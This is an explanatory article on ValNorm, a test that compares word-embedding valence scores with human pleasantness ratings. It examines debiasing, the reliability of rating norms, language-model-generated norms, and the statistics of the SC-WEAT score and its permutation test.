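# ValNorm: testing the semantic quality of word embeddings, before and after debiasing, with human ratings of pleasantness

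## Word embeddings, their biases and the need to check what debiasing leaves

ValNorm tests word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as vectors (lists of numbers). Toney and Caliskan (2021) introduced it in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*. The test estimates how pleasant each word is from its vector, compares the estimates with people's ratings, and scores the embedding by how well the two agree. Researchers have since run ValNorm before and after altering an embedding to remove a gender stereotype or a grammatical signal, to check whether the rest of the meaning remains. They need this check because embeddings acquire prejudice in the same way that they acquire meaning.

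### Meaning from neighbouring words

Linguists observed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word that few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has met spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. A program can get to the same place by counting. It goes through a large body of text and tallies, for every word, which other words stand within a few places of it. The row of tallies is a vector for that word. Here are the textbook's counts from Wikipedia for three words and three of their neighbours:

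| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity. One multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (the sum is the dot product), and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For "digital" and "information" the dot product is 1670×3325 + 1683×3982 + 5×5 = 12,254,481, the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, and the cosine is 0.996. For "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018. "Information" has roughly twice the counts of "digital", but this doesn't affect the cosine, which depends only on direction. Without the division,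 frequent words would look similar to almost everything.

Embeddings in practical use are more compact than tables of counts. The word2vec program of 2013 starts by giving each word a random vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, and adjusts the vectors as it processes the text. When "apricot" appears near "jam", the program moves their vectors slightly closer together and moves "apricot" away from a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. GloVe, another common method, fits its vectors to co-occurrence statistics for the whole body of text. Neither method is given definitions. The individual numbers in a vector have no clear interpretation, so any information about meaning lies in the angles between vectors and in their directions.

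Both methods produce static vectors, so "mouse" has one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. Language models instead compute a new, contextual vector for each word in each sentence. By 2026 large language models have replaced static embeddings in most applications, though researchers in psychology and social science still use static embeddings to study text. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that static vectors remain attractive for measurement. A researcher can draw a line between two opposed groups of words, see where other words fall along it, and check the result by looking at the nearest neighbours. Contextual vectors carry more meaning, but they mix it with information about word frequency, punctuation and sentence structure.

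In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection*, for example, Deng and Li (2026) trained static vectors on posts from Keep, a Chinese fitness app, and used them to score what 177,829 users wrote. To measure commitment to a goal, they placed words like "persist" at one end of a scale and words like "quit" at the other. They preferred static vectors because these stay fixed once training ends, whereas a language model's output can change with the prompt or the model version. They checked the embedding itself fairly lightly, by retrieving neighbours for 50 common fitness terms and counting 90 per cent of the neighbours as relevant. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still give embeddings a separate chapter in the August 2026 release of their textbook, in the volume on large language models.

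### Stereotypes in the same geometry

Text contains its writers' prejudices as well as their vocabulary, and a word embedding learned from neighbouring words picks up both. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed this with analogies in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. Subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, the same arithmetic led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They then generated 150 word pairs that fit the pattern "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each pair to ten crowd workers. At least half of the ten judged 72 pairs appropriate to gender, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

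*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced a more systematic instrument, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words with two buttons. People are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than when the pairing is reversed. WEAT uses cosine similarities between word vectors in place of reaction times.

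The flower test uses four word lists, which *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2019) reprints in full: 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words (among them "caress", "loyal" and "sunrise") and 25 unpleasant ones ("filth", "hatred", "vomit"). The pleasant and unpleasant words serve as anchor words. The score for "tulip" is its average cosine with the pleasant anchors minus its average cosine with the unpleasant anchors, so a positive score means that "tulip" leans to the pleasant side. The test scores every flower and insect this way, then compares the average for flowers with the average for insects. Dividing the gap between these averages by the spread of all fifty scores gives an effect size, and reshuffling the fifty words into random groups shows how often chance would produce a gap as large.

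A large effect means only that flowers lean further towards the pleasant words than insects do, and insects may lean that way too. A single effect size with its p-value cannot show whether they do, which is part of the motivation for *ML-EAT* (2024), a multilevel version of the test.

In GloVe vectors trained on web text, Caliskan and colleagues found, as expected, that flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did. When they used first names instead, names common among African Americans, such as "Leroy" and "Shaniqua", lay closer to the unpleasant words than names like "Brad" and "Courtney" did. Other associations matched facts, such as the share of women in different occupations. Caliskan and colleagues describe machine learning as capturing all of these regularities "along with the rest of semantics". This makes debiasing an embedding difficult, because the unpleasantness of "vomit"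 and the prejudice against a name are both measured as differences between average cosines, and only a person can judge which is knowledge and which is bias.

### Removing a direction

Debiasing means changing an embedding so that it carries less of an unwanted association. The method that many later ones build on comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and its core is one subtraction. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender ("she" and "he", "daughter" and "son" and so on), computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among those differences. Call this direction *g* and give it length 1. For any word vector *w*, the dot product *w*·*g* measures how far the word extends along *g*, and (*w*·*g*)*g* is the part of the vector that lies along it. Debiasing takes that part away:

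$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector has no gender component, since *w*′·*g* = *w*·*g* − (*w*·*g*)(*g*·*g*), and *g*·*g* is 1. In two dimensions, for example, with *g* = (1, 0), the word vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). Bolukbasi and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1. They apply the subtraction only to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and not to words like "father", whose definition includes a gender. They also adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both, a step they call equalizing.

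When debiasing works, it removes the stereotype and keeps the subject matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "football" to "softball". Before debiasing, the five at the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Most of the jobs stereotypically associated with women had dropped out of the top five, and two more ball players had entered it.

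Debiasing may not always work so neatly. The gender direction *g* is estimated from a handful of word pairs, and the words in a pair differ in more than gender. "Man" is also a verb, as in manning a station, and so is "grandfather". To grandfather a regulation is to let existing cases keep to the old rule. These other senses affect the estimate of *g*. Equalizing can also remove a useful distinction. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and equalizing the two words removes part of the basis for doing so.

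The subtraction removes everything that lies along *g*, whatever its source. If pleasant words sit, on average, slightly further towards the female end of *g* than unpleasant words, removing gender also removes a little pleasantness. How much meaning is lost with this one direction out of 300 depends on the embedding and the direction, and cannot be determined from the formula alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore listed two goals, reducing bias and keeping the embedding useful, and tested for both. Meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this sort of debiasing reduces bias without eliminating it, so an embedding can keep its meaning and much of its bias.

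### Testing what remains

There are two established ways to evaluate an embedding. Extrinsic evaluation uses the vectors in a system that does some task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones, and measures how well the system performs. Intrinsic evaluation compares the vectors directly with human judgments about words, usually judgments of similarity. In the SimLex-999 collection, for instance, people rated the similarity of "vanish" and "disappear" at 9.8 out of 10 and that of "hole" and "agreement" at 0.3. The cosines between a good embedding's word vectors should rank the pairs in much the same order.

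Jurafsky and Martin consider extrinsic evaluation the more important of the two, which seems right for someone with one application in mind. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, agrees about the single application but points out that an embedding's results on one task do not predict its results on another. Tagging parts of speech, for example, calls for vectors that put all verbs together, whatever they mean. Extrinsic tests therefore cannot provide an overall measure of quality. In intrinsic tests, human raters interpret similarity differently, and Bakarov reports that the scores do not correlate with extrinsic ones. Still, an intrinsic test is well suited to checking what debiasing leaves, because it needs only the vectors and a list of ratings. Anyone can run it on the same embedding before and after the change, without training another system that might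 affect the comparison.

ValNorm is an intrinsic test that uses valence instead of similarity. Valence is psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word's meaning. The first preprint, *ValNorm* (2020), appeared on 6 June 2020 under a different title, which described a "new word embedding intrinsic evaluation method" and valence biases consistent "over decades". Toney and Caliskan published the final version in November 2021 at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), with seven languages instead of six and centuries instead of decades. They claim that word vectors predict human ratings of pleasantness so well (with a correlation of 0.88 for 399 English words), and so consistently across languages and periods, that the strength of the prediction can measure an embedding's quality.

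Toney and Caliskan presented ValNorm as a general test of quality, an alternative to the similarity tests, and as a way to study which associations people share. They found that the pleasantness of ordinary words varied little between languages, while gender stereotypes varied a good deal. Although debiasing was not the paper's subject, two passages in *ValNorm* point towards its later use with debiased embeddings. The first reports a high score for ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding with reduced social biases. The second describes a WEAT for the stereotype that links science with men, which gave a reversed result in Polish. Most of the science words on the Polish list were grammatically feminine nouns, and when Toney and Caliskan removed the direction for grammatical gender, the result moved towards the stereotype. They left the matter to future work.

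Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, removed the grammatical gender signal from the vectors of several gendered languages before measuring bias. Removing it could have damaged the words' meanings, so they used ValNorm to check the altered embeddings.

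## The human ratings of pleasantness

ValNorm compares an embedding with averages of people's ratings. Its result therefore depends partly on who the raters were, what question they answered and which words they saw.

### What valence is and how researchers collect it

Psychologists use the term valence for events and objects as well as words. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as good–bad, heavy–light and strong–weak. They found three main dimensions in the answers, which were evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later research on emotion words found three similar dimensions, called valence, dominance and arousal. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) gives the examples that "banquet" is more positive than "funeral", "fight" is more dominant than "delicate", and "nervous" is more aroused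 than "lazy". ValNorm uses only valence.

To produce valence norms, researchers ask a group of people to rate a list of words and publish the average rating for each word. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (2013), Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 75 cents to rate about 350 words. On the valence scale, raters recorded their first reaction to how each word made them feel, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). Every list opened with the same ten words, ranging from "jail" to "free", to give raters a sense of the whole scale. Warriner and colleagues later reversed the ratings, so a high number in the published norms means a pleasant word.

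Some raters had evidently used the scale backwards, since they rated "jail" as making them very happy. Warriner and colleagues flipped these ratings, about 9 per cent of the completed lists, and then dropped any list that still had almost no correlation with the average. This cleaning is sensible, but it leaves ratings that agree somewhat more than those of everyone who took part.

### The three English lists

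ValNorm's best-known result uses the smallest of its English lists, which comes from *Words high and low in pleasantness* (Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji, 1986). Bellezza and colleagues wanted a catalogue of emotionally strong words because no sizeable one existed. They began with 1,545 words, which 26 to 33 college students rated for pleasantness, and kept 274 for their high or low ratings. They then added 125 words from an earlier study, and new groups of 62 to 76 students rated all 399 on five-point scales for pleasantness, imagery and familiarity. About two thirds of the words on the list were therefore chosen because they were not neutral.

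Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) in 1999. It covers 1,034 words, each rated by about 50 people, and became the standard resource for research on emotion in language. The raters were psychology students, who answered with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures whose expressions run from unhappy to happy. *Measuring emotion* (1994) compared this picture scale with an older questionnaire and emphasized that it requires only three simple judgments, of pleasure, arousal and dominance, instead of 18 separate ratings.

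Warriner and colleagues wanted to extend ANEW to most well-known English content words. They took nearly all of its words and added members of categories such as diseases, occupations and taboo words. They then added frequent words that at least 70 per cent of people in a previous study had known, which brought the total to 13,915. Their 1,827 raters were spread over three scales, and only about 700 rated valence. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings. Toney and Caliskan describe these raters as using the manikin scale too, but Warriner and colleagues left out the manikins and used numbered buttons.

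Toney and Caliskan compared the average ratings of the 381 words that all three lists share, and every pair of lists correlated at 0.97 or higher. The first list appeared in 1986, not 1995 as they state, so the agreement spans 27 years. It also holds across two kinds of rater (students and online workers) and three ways of answering. For these words, at least, the choice of list makes little difference.

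### Six more languages

For German, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, Toney and Caliskan used adaptations of ANEW. Experts had translated the original words, and native speakers had rated the translations on the nine-point scale, except in German, where the scale ran from −3 to 3. This difference doesn't affect correlations, which don't depend on the units of measurement. Redondo, Fraga and colleagues collected ratings from 720 participants for *The Spanish adaptation of ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words)*. The Portuguese version used ratings from 958 college students, who each rated about 60 words, or roughly 55 raters per word.

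The Chinese list is a separate collection of 5,512 words, not a translation of ANEW. Only four people rated the words, all trained beforehand in a psychological model of emotion. They may apply a definition more consistently than students do, but their average is a weaker guide to how Chinese speakers in general feel about the words.

Toney and Caliskan correlated the ratings for each pair of languages:

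| | English | German | Polish | Portuguese | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English | | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| German | | | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Polish | | | | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | | | | | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | | | | | | 0.88 |

The ratings in the five European languages other than Turkish correlate with one another at 0.92 or above. The Turkish ratings correlate with those in any other language at no more than 0.88, and their correlation with the Chinese ratings is the lowest in the table.

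All seven lists share 143 words, and Toney and Caliskan computed how much each word's rating varies across languages. Ratings varied least for "terrific", "loyal", "humor", "hatred" and "depression", and most for "execution", "party", "vomit", "malaria" and "torture". The standard deviation for "execution" is about twelve times that for "terrific". Ambiguity probably explains the variation for "execution" and "party". An execution can be a killing or the carrying out of a plan, a party can be a celebration or a political organisation, and a translator has to pick one meaning. The variation for "vomit" is harder to explain this way. Raters in different languages gave it rather different scores, though no doubt everyone agrees that it is unpleasant, as Toney and Caliskan write elsewhere in the paper.

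### What an average leaves out

ValNorm uses the average rating for each word, which doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. An average of 5 on a nine-point scale could come from twenty people who all chose 5, or from ten who chose 1 and ten who chose 9. In the norms of Warriner and colleagues, the standard deviation of the valence ratings for a word was 1.68 points on average. It was smaller for very pleasant and very unpleasant words, larger for neutral ones, and unusually large for swear words and sexual terms. Part of the disagreement over taboo words was between men and women. Men gave higher valence ratings to most of these words, and also to words for weapons.

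Averages can be stable even when individuals have little in common. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r*, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where reliability means the correlation one would expect with the average of another, similar group of *k* people. With *r* = 0.2, which is slight agreement, 16 raters give 3.2/4 = 0.8. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to collecting word ratings, treat 0.2 as a usual minimum for such scales and 10 to 20 raters as generally enough. So when Toney and Caliskan call the correlation of 0.97 between the English lists "inter-rater reliability", the term needs some care. It shows that groups agree with groups.

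Groups of raters share some social attitudes. Warriner and colleagues report that "firefighter" was rated positive and "police officer" negative, and that "lawyer", "dentist" and "manager" all fell below the middle of the list. Norms used to check a debiased embedding may therefore contain some of the kinds of association that debiasing aims to remove. Bellezza's list is safer in this respect than Warriner's, which includes occupations by design, though Bellezza's does include "nazi" and "woman". Differences between groups of raters were small overall. By a strict test, men and women differed on the valence of fewer than 100 of nearly 14,000 words, as did younger and older raters. More and less educated raters differed on closer to 200.

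### How noise limits the correlation

Even a perfect embedding could not correlate perfectly with ratings that contain chance variation. The rule for this is known as attenuation. If two measures have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their chance errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 \, r_2}$$

The largest observable correlation is therefore $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, reached when the true correlation is 1. Conde and colleagues give the example of human ratings with a reliability of 0.8. A noise-free predictor can then correlate with them at no more than $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89.

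Researchers often estimate the reliability of average ratings by splitting the raters randomly into two halves and correlating the two sets of averages. Warriner and colleagues got 0.914 for valence and 0.689 for arousal. If 0.914 is the reliability of the full average, the highest correlation a measure could be expected to have with the valence ratings is about 0.96. If it is the reliability of an average over only half the raters, the full average is more reliable and the limit is about 0.98.

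The agreement between lists shows how high a perfect embedding could score on Bellezza's list despite noise in the ratings. Two lists can correlate at 0.97 only if the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.97², or 0.94. Neither reliability can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.94, and a perfect embedding could reach 0.97 or more. ValNorm's best score on this list is 0.88, and dividing by 0.97 to correct for noise raises it only to 0.91. Noise in the ratings therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the gap between 0.88 and 1. The rest must come from the embedding or from how ValNorm measures pleasantness with it.

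Comparisons between languages are less secure. Suppose that the Turkish averages had a reliability of 0.8 and the Spanish ones 0.95. Even if Turkish and Spanish speakers had identical tastes, their average ratings would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.76}$, or 0.87, close to the 0.88 in the table. Without knowing the reliability of each list, nobody can tell how much of the lower agreement for Turkish is cultural. Noise is less of a problem when comparing results before and after debiasing, because both correlations use the same human ratings.

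### How the choice of words raises it

The mix of words on a list matters more than noise. Take two lists of four words, with invented ratings on a nine-point scale, and a method that misses every rating by exactly one point:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong words: human rating | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | |
| Strong words: prediction | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.93 |
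| Neutral words: human rating | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | |
| Neutral words: prediction | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.58 |

The errors are the same in both lists: one point too high, two too low, one too high. Yet the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.58. A correlation measures error against the spread of the ratings, and the neutral words have little spread. When the errors are unrelated to the ratings, as they are here,

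$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + E}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the ratings and *E* the variance of the errors. For the strong words *V* is 6.5, for the neutral words it is 0.5, and *E* is 1 for both.

Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o how concrete or abstract English expressions are. Its answers correlated with human ratings at 0.81 over 62,889 expressions, but at 0.56 over 486 common idioms, most of which it placed low on the scale. They attribute part of the drop to the narrower range.

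Bellezza's list favours a high correlation because its makers selected most of the words for high or low pleasantness. Warriner's is a broad sample of the vocabulary, with thousands of neutral words like "industry" and "hat". Raters also disagree most about neutral words, so a list full of them has more noise as well as less spread. ValNorm scores highest on Bellezza's list, and Toney and Caliskan suggest this is because the list was designed to measure valence and is small. The first reason is sound, but small size by itself makes a correlation less certain, not higher. A score of 0.88 on Bellezza's words does not predict how well the same embedding would order the ordinary words in between.

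### Larger lists, and ratings by language models

Researchers now have much larger norms than the ones ValNorm started with. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, covered about 20,000 words with a different method, best–worst scaling. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most and least positive, and a word's score came from how often they made each choice for it. The 2025 version, the NRC VAD Lexicon v2, returned to a rating scale to add about 25,000 more words and 10,000 common phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries.

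For valence, Mohammad reports a split-half reliability of 0.99 with about eight ratings per term, against 0.914 for Warriner's norms with two or three times as many. It probably helped that Mohammad mixed in questions with known answers and discarded everyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. The instructions probably helped too. Mohammad told raters to choose the options "that most English speakers will agree with", whereas Warriner and colleagues asked how a word made the rater feel, and people differ less in their guesses about general opinion than in their own reactions. Asking about general opinion suits ValNorm, which is meant to test for widely shared meaning, but it means that the 0.99 does not measure how similarly people feel about the words. About 95 per cent of Mohammad's raters lived in the United States.

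The newest source of norms is language models. To obtain valence ratings, Martínez and colleagues gave GPT-4o one word at a time and asked for a number from 1 to 9, with three examples for each end of the scale. They did not simply record the model's first choice. They took the probability that the model assigned to each number and computed the weighted average, which gives finer distinctions. Then they compared the results with three sets of human norms, including a list of several thousand words from the University of Glasgow:

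| | Warriner | Glasgow | Mohammad 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner | | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Glasgow | 0.92 | | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o agrees with each human list about as well as the human lists agree with one another. Agreement among the human lists is lower than the 0.97 that Toney and Caliskan found, as one would expect for thousands of words of every kind. Valence is among the easier qualities for language models to rate. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared several models with the Glasgow ratings and found closer agreement on valence than on dominance or on how masculine or feminine a word seems.

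A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ in other ways. Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's valence ratings were distributed along the scale quite differently from people's, and suggest using the rank order of the words for some purposes. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) collected repeated ratings from GPT-4o, as if from a group of participants. For one set of photographs, the average ratings correlated with human valence ratings at 0.89, but the individual ratings varied less than people's do.

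Such norms are easy to produce and already outnumber the human ones. Martínez and colleagues released estimates for 126,397 English words, and Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) released them for 167,000 German words. There are two reasons to be cautious about running ValNorm on these norms, although doing so would be easy.

One problem is contamination. ANEW and Warriner's norms have been on the internet for years, so a language model may have seen them in training. Its agreement with them would then be partly memory, and might not extend to words outside the lists. Conde and colleagues recommend checking against new human ratings. In one such check they cite, about 20 people rated 100 words, and the correlation with the model's valence estimates exceeded 0.9. This is reassuring, but the researchers had picked the words to cover a wide range of valence, which makes a high correlation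 more likely. Conde and colleagues still advise using model ratings to supplement human ones, not replace them.

The other reason is specific to ValNorm. Embeddings and language models both learn from text, so they can make the same errors. Suppose that "hospital" occurs mostly near words for illness and injury, and that both an embedding and a language model consequently rate it less pleasant than people do. The embedding's error would then count as a success when compared with the model's ratings. The attenuation formula assumes independent errors, so shared errors can raise a correlation above the formula's ceiling.

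It is unclear how large the effect would be. In the comparison by Martínez and colleagues, an older set of valence estimates computed from word2vec vectors correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's ratings and at 0.81 to 0.84 with the three human lists, so using the model's ratings instead would have changed little in that case. The word2vec estimates correlated at 0.89 with another set of estimates that was also computed from word vectors. Shared error may not fully explain this higher correlation, because both sets had been fitted to Warriner's ratings and neither contains the noise of human raters, but agreement between similar methods does seem to be inflated.

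Language models also agree with each other. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities. On valence, only 4.8 per cent of the variation came from individual models rating particular words in their own way, the lowest share for any quality. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first. Agreement with people, averaged over all 14 qualities, was only moderate, between 0.48 and 0.67 depending on the model. That average is a poor guide to valence alone because it includes qualities such as taste, smell and humour.

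Human ratings may soon be hard to separate from model ratings. Conde and colleagues warn that online participants can now have a chatbot fill in the scale for them, and recommend checking whether anyone's answers are closer to a popular model's than to the other participants'. The students who rated words for Bellezza and for ANEW, and the Mechanical Turk workers of 2012, did not have chatbots, which is a good reason to keep using the old lists.

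## How a word's valence is read from its vector

ValNorm scores each word from the embedding alone and compares these scores with the human ratings. WEAT compares two groups of words and gives a single result, but Caliskan and colleagues also had a version for single words. They used it with male and female anchor words to score occupations and first names by gender. Toney and Caliskan kept the formula but replaced the anchors with pleasant and unpleasant words. They call this version the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT.

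### The formula and its geometry

Let *w* be the vector of the target word, *A* the set of 25 pleasant anchor words and *B* the set of 25 unpleasant ones. The word valence score is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)}{\text{std-dev}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(w, x)}$$

SC-WEAT takes the difference of averages that WEAT computes for words like "tulip" and divides it by the standard deviation of the word's fifty cosines with the anchor words. The pleasant anchors include "freedom", "health", "diamond", "diploma" and "vacation", and the unpleasant ones include "murder", "poverty", "divorce", "stink" and "cancer".

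The top of the fraction has a simple geometric meaning, because the average of several dot products with one vector equals the dot product of that vector with the average of the others. Write *ŵ* for the target vector scaled to length 1, and *ā* and *b̄* for the averages of the scaled pleasant and unpleasant anchors. Then

$$\text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b) = \hat{w} \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

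The vector *ā* − *b̄* points from the average unpleasant anchor to the average pleasant one. The top of the fraction therefore measures how far the word extends along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, in the same way that *w*·*g* measured how far a word extends along the gender direction. (It also contains the length of the axis, which is the same for every word.)

In two dimensions, suppose that *ā* = (0.6, 0.3) and *b̄* = (0.2, 0.3), so that the axis is (0.4, 0). A word at (0.8, 0.6) has an average cosine of 0.66 with the pleasant anchors and 0.34 with the unpleasant ones. The difference is 0.32, which is 0.8 × 0.4. The word's second coordinate adds 0.18 to both averages, so it cancels when they are subtracted. In the same way, whatever the two sets of anchors have in common on average does not affect the numerator. This is useful because word vectors reflect more than valence. The vectors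 for "murder" and "miracle", for example, also reflect that both words are English nouns of moderate frequency.

### What the division does

If the formula stopped there, the score would be a plain projection. Dividing by the standard deviation changes its meaning, as an example with only two anchors on each side shows:

| | Cosines with pleasant anchors | Cosines with unpleasant anchors | Difference of averages | Standard deviation of all four | Score |
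|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.158 | 1.90 |
| Word 2 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.079 | 1.90 |
| Word 3 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.269 | 1.49 |

Word 2 leans half as far towards the pleasant anchors as word 1 but gets the same score. Word 3 leans further than either but gets a lower score, because it is much closer to one pleasant anchor than to the other. The score measures how cleanly a word's cosines separate the two sets of anchors, regardless of how far apart the sets lie.

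One can see why by splitting the standard deviation into its parts. Call the difference of averages *D*, and let *s*² be the variance of the cosines within a set, averaged over the two sets. When the sets are equally large, the variance of all the cosines together is *s*² + *D*²/4, so

$$\text{score} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2 + D^2/4}}$$

Only the ratio of *D* to *s* matters. It is 6 for both word 1 and word 2. If *s* is zero, the score is exactly 2 or −2, and any scatter within the sets brings it closer to zero, so no score can be larger than 2 in size. The same limit follows from another description of the score, which will be useful below. Label each pleasant anchor +1 and each unpleasant anchor −1. The score is then twice the Pearson correlation between the labels and the cosines, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. (Some programs compute a standard deviation by dividing by one less than the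 number of values. With fifty anchors this lowers every score by 1 per cent, which makes no difference to ValNorm.)

Toney and Caliskan describe the score as Cohen's *d*, a common measure of the difference between two groups, and follow the convention that 0.8 counts as large. Strictly, Cohen's *d* is *D* divided by *s*, and it has no upper limit. The two measures are close for weak associations, where a Cohen's *d* of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 0.74. They differ more for strong ones, where a Cohen's *d* of 3 corresponds to a score of 1.66, and one of 6 to only 1.90. Very pleasant words therefore bunch together near the top of the scale. This may do little harm, since the human ratings are also on a bounded scale.

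*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) also describes the WEAT effect size as a measure of separation between distributions. Distributions can be cleanly separated even when the difference between them is very small, and a score calculated without neutral words for comparison does not show this. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds neutral words and words about people in general to the WEAT word lists as controls. In one of the tests, the words that were supposed to be associated were somewhat closer together, but their distances hardly differed from those of the neutral words. Individual words varied a great deal around the average, and some were closer to the attributes of the opposite stereotype than to those of their own.

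The division lets a word score high even if its vector is nearly at right angles to all fifty anchors, as long as its small cosines are larger for the pleasant anchors than for the unpleasant ones. Toney and Caliskan consider the effect size more sensitive than the plain cosines used in similarity tests. If it is, it is also more sensitive to noise. A rare word with a poorly estimated vector may have cosines that are close to zero and differ largely by accident, and the division enlarges these differences to the same scale as those of other words.

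### The permutation test

Caliskan and colleagues gave no p-value for the score of a single word, so Toney and Caliskan added one. They use a permutation test like WEAT's, but shuffle the anchor words instead of the target words. The test randomly splits the word's fifty cosines into two sets of 25 and computes the score again. The p-value is the share of all such splits that give a higher score than the real sets. A p-value below 0.05 marks the word as significantly pleasant, and one above 0.95 as significantly unpleasant.

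Toney and Caliskan put the number of deals at 50!, or about 3.04 × 10⁶⁴, and conclude that no computer could go through them all. This figure counts every order in which the words could stand within their sets, though the order has no effect on an average. The number of distinct splits is

$$\frac{50!}{25! \times 25!} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{14}$$

Testing every split for one word would take about four years at a million splits per second. A random sample of ten thousand is enough to estimate a p-value near 0.05 to within about half a percentage point.

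Toney and Caliskan took a different shortcut. They found that the scores from random splits follow a normal distribution, estimated its mean and variance, and read the p-value off the curve. In fact both can be worked out in advance. Shuffling only moves the same fifty cosines between the sets, so their overall standard deviation stays the same, and the score is still twice a correlation with the labels. When the labels are shuffled at random, the correlation between them and *n* fixed numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). With 50 anchors that is 1/7. The shuffled scores therefore have a standard deviation of 2/7, or about 0.286, for every word in every embedding. On the normal approximation,

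$$p = 1 - \Phi(3.5 \times \text{score})$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. A score of 0.47 gives a p-value of 0.05, and a score of 0.8 gives about 0.003.

This formula undermines one of the claims in the ValNorm paper. Toney and Caliskan report that p-values and effect sizes have a rank correlation of at least 0.99, "indicating statistically significant results". But the p-value is the score on another scale, where high scores have low p-values, so the two must rank the words in opposite order. Three words with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have p-values of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.15. The rank correlation is perfect, but none of the three is significant. An embedding made of random numbers would produce the same correlation, with only about one word in ten beyond either threshold.

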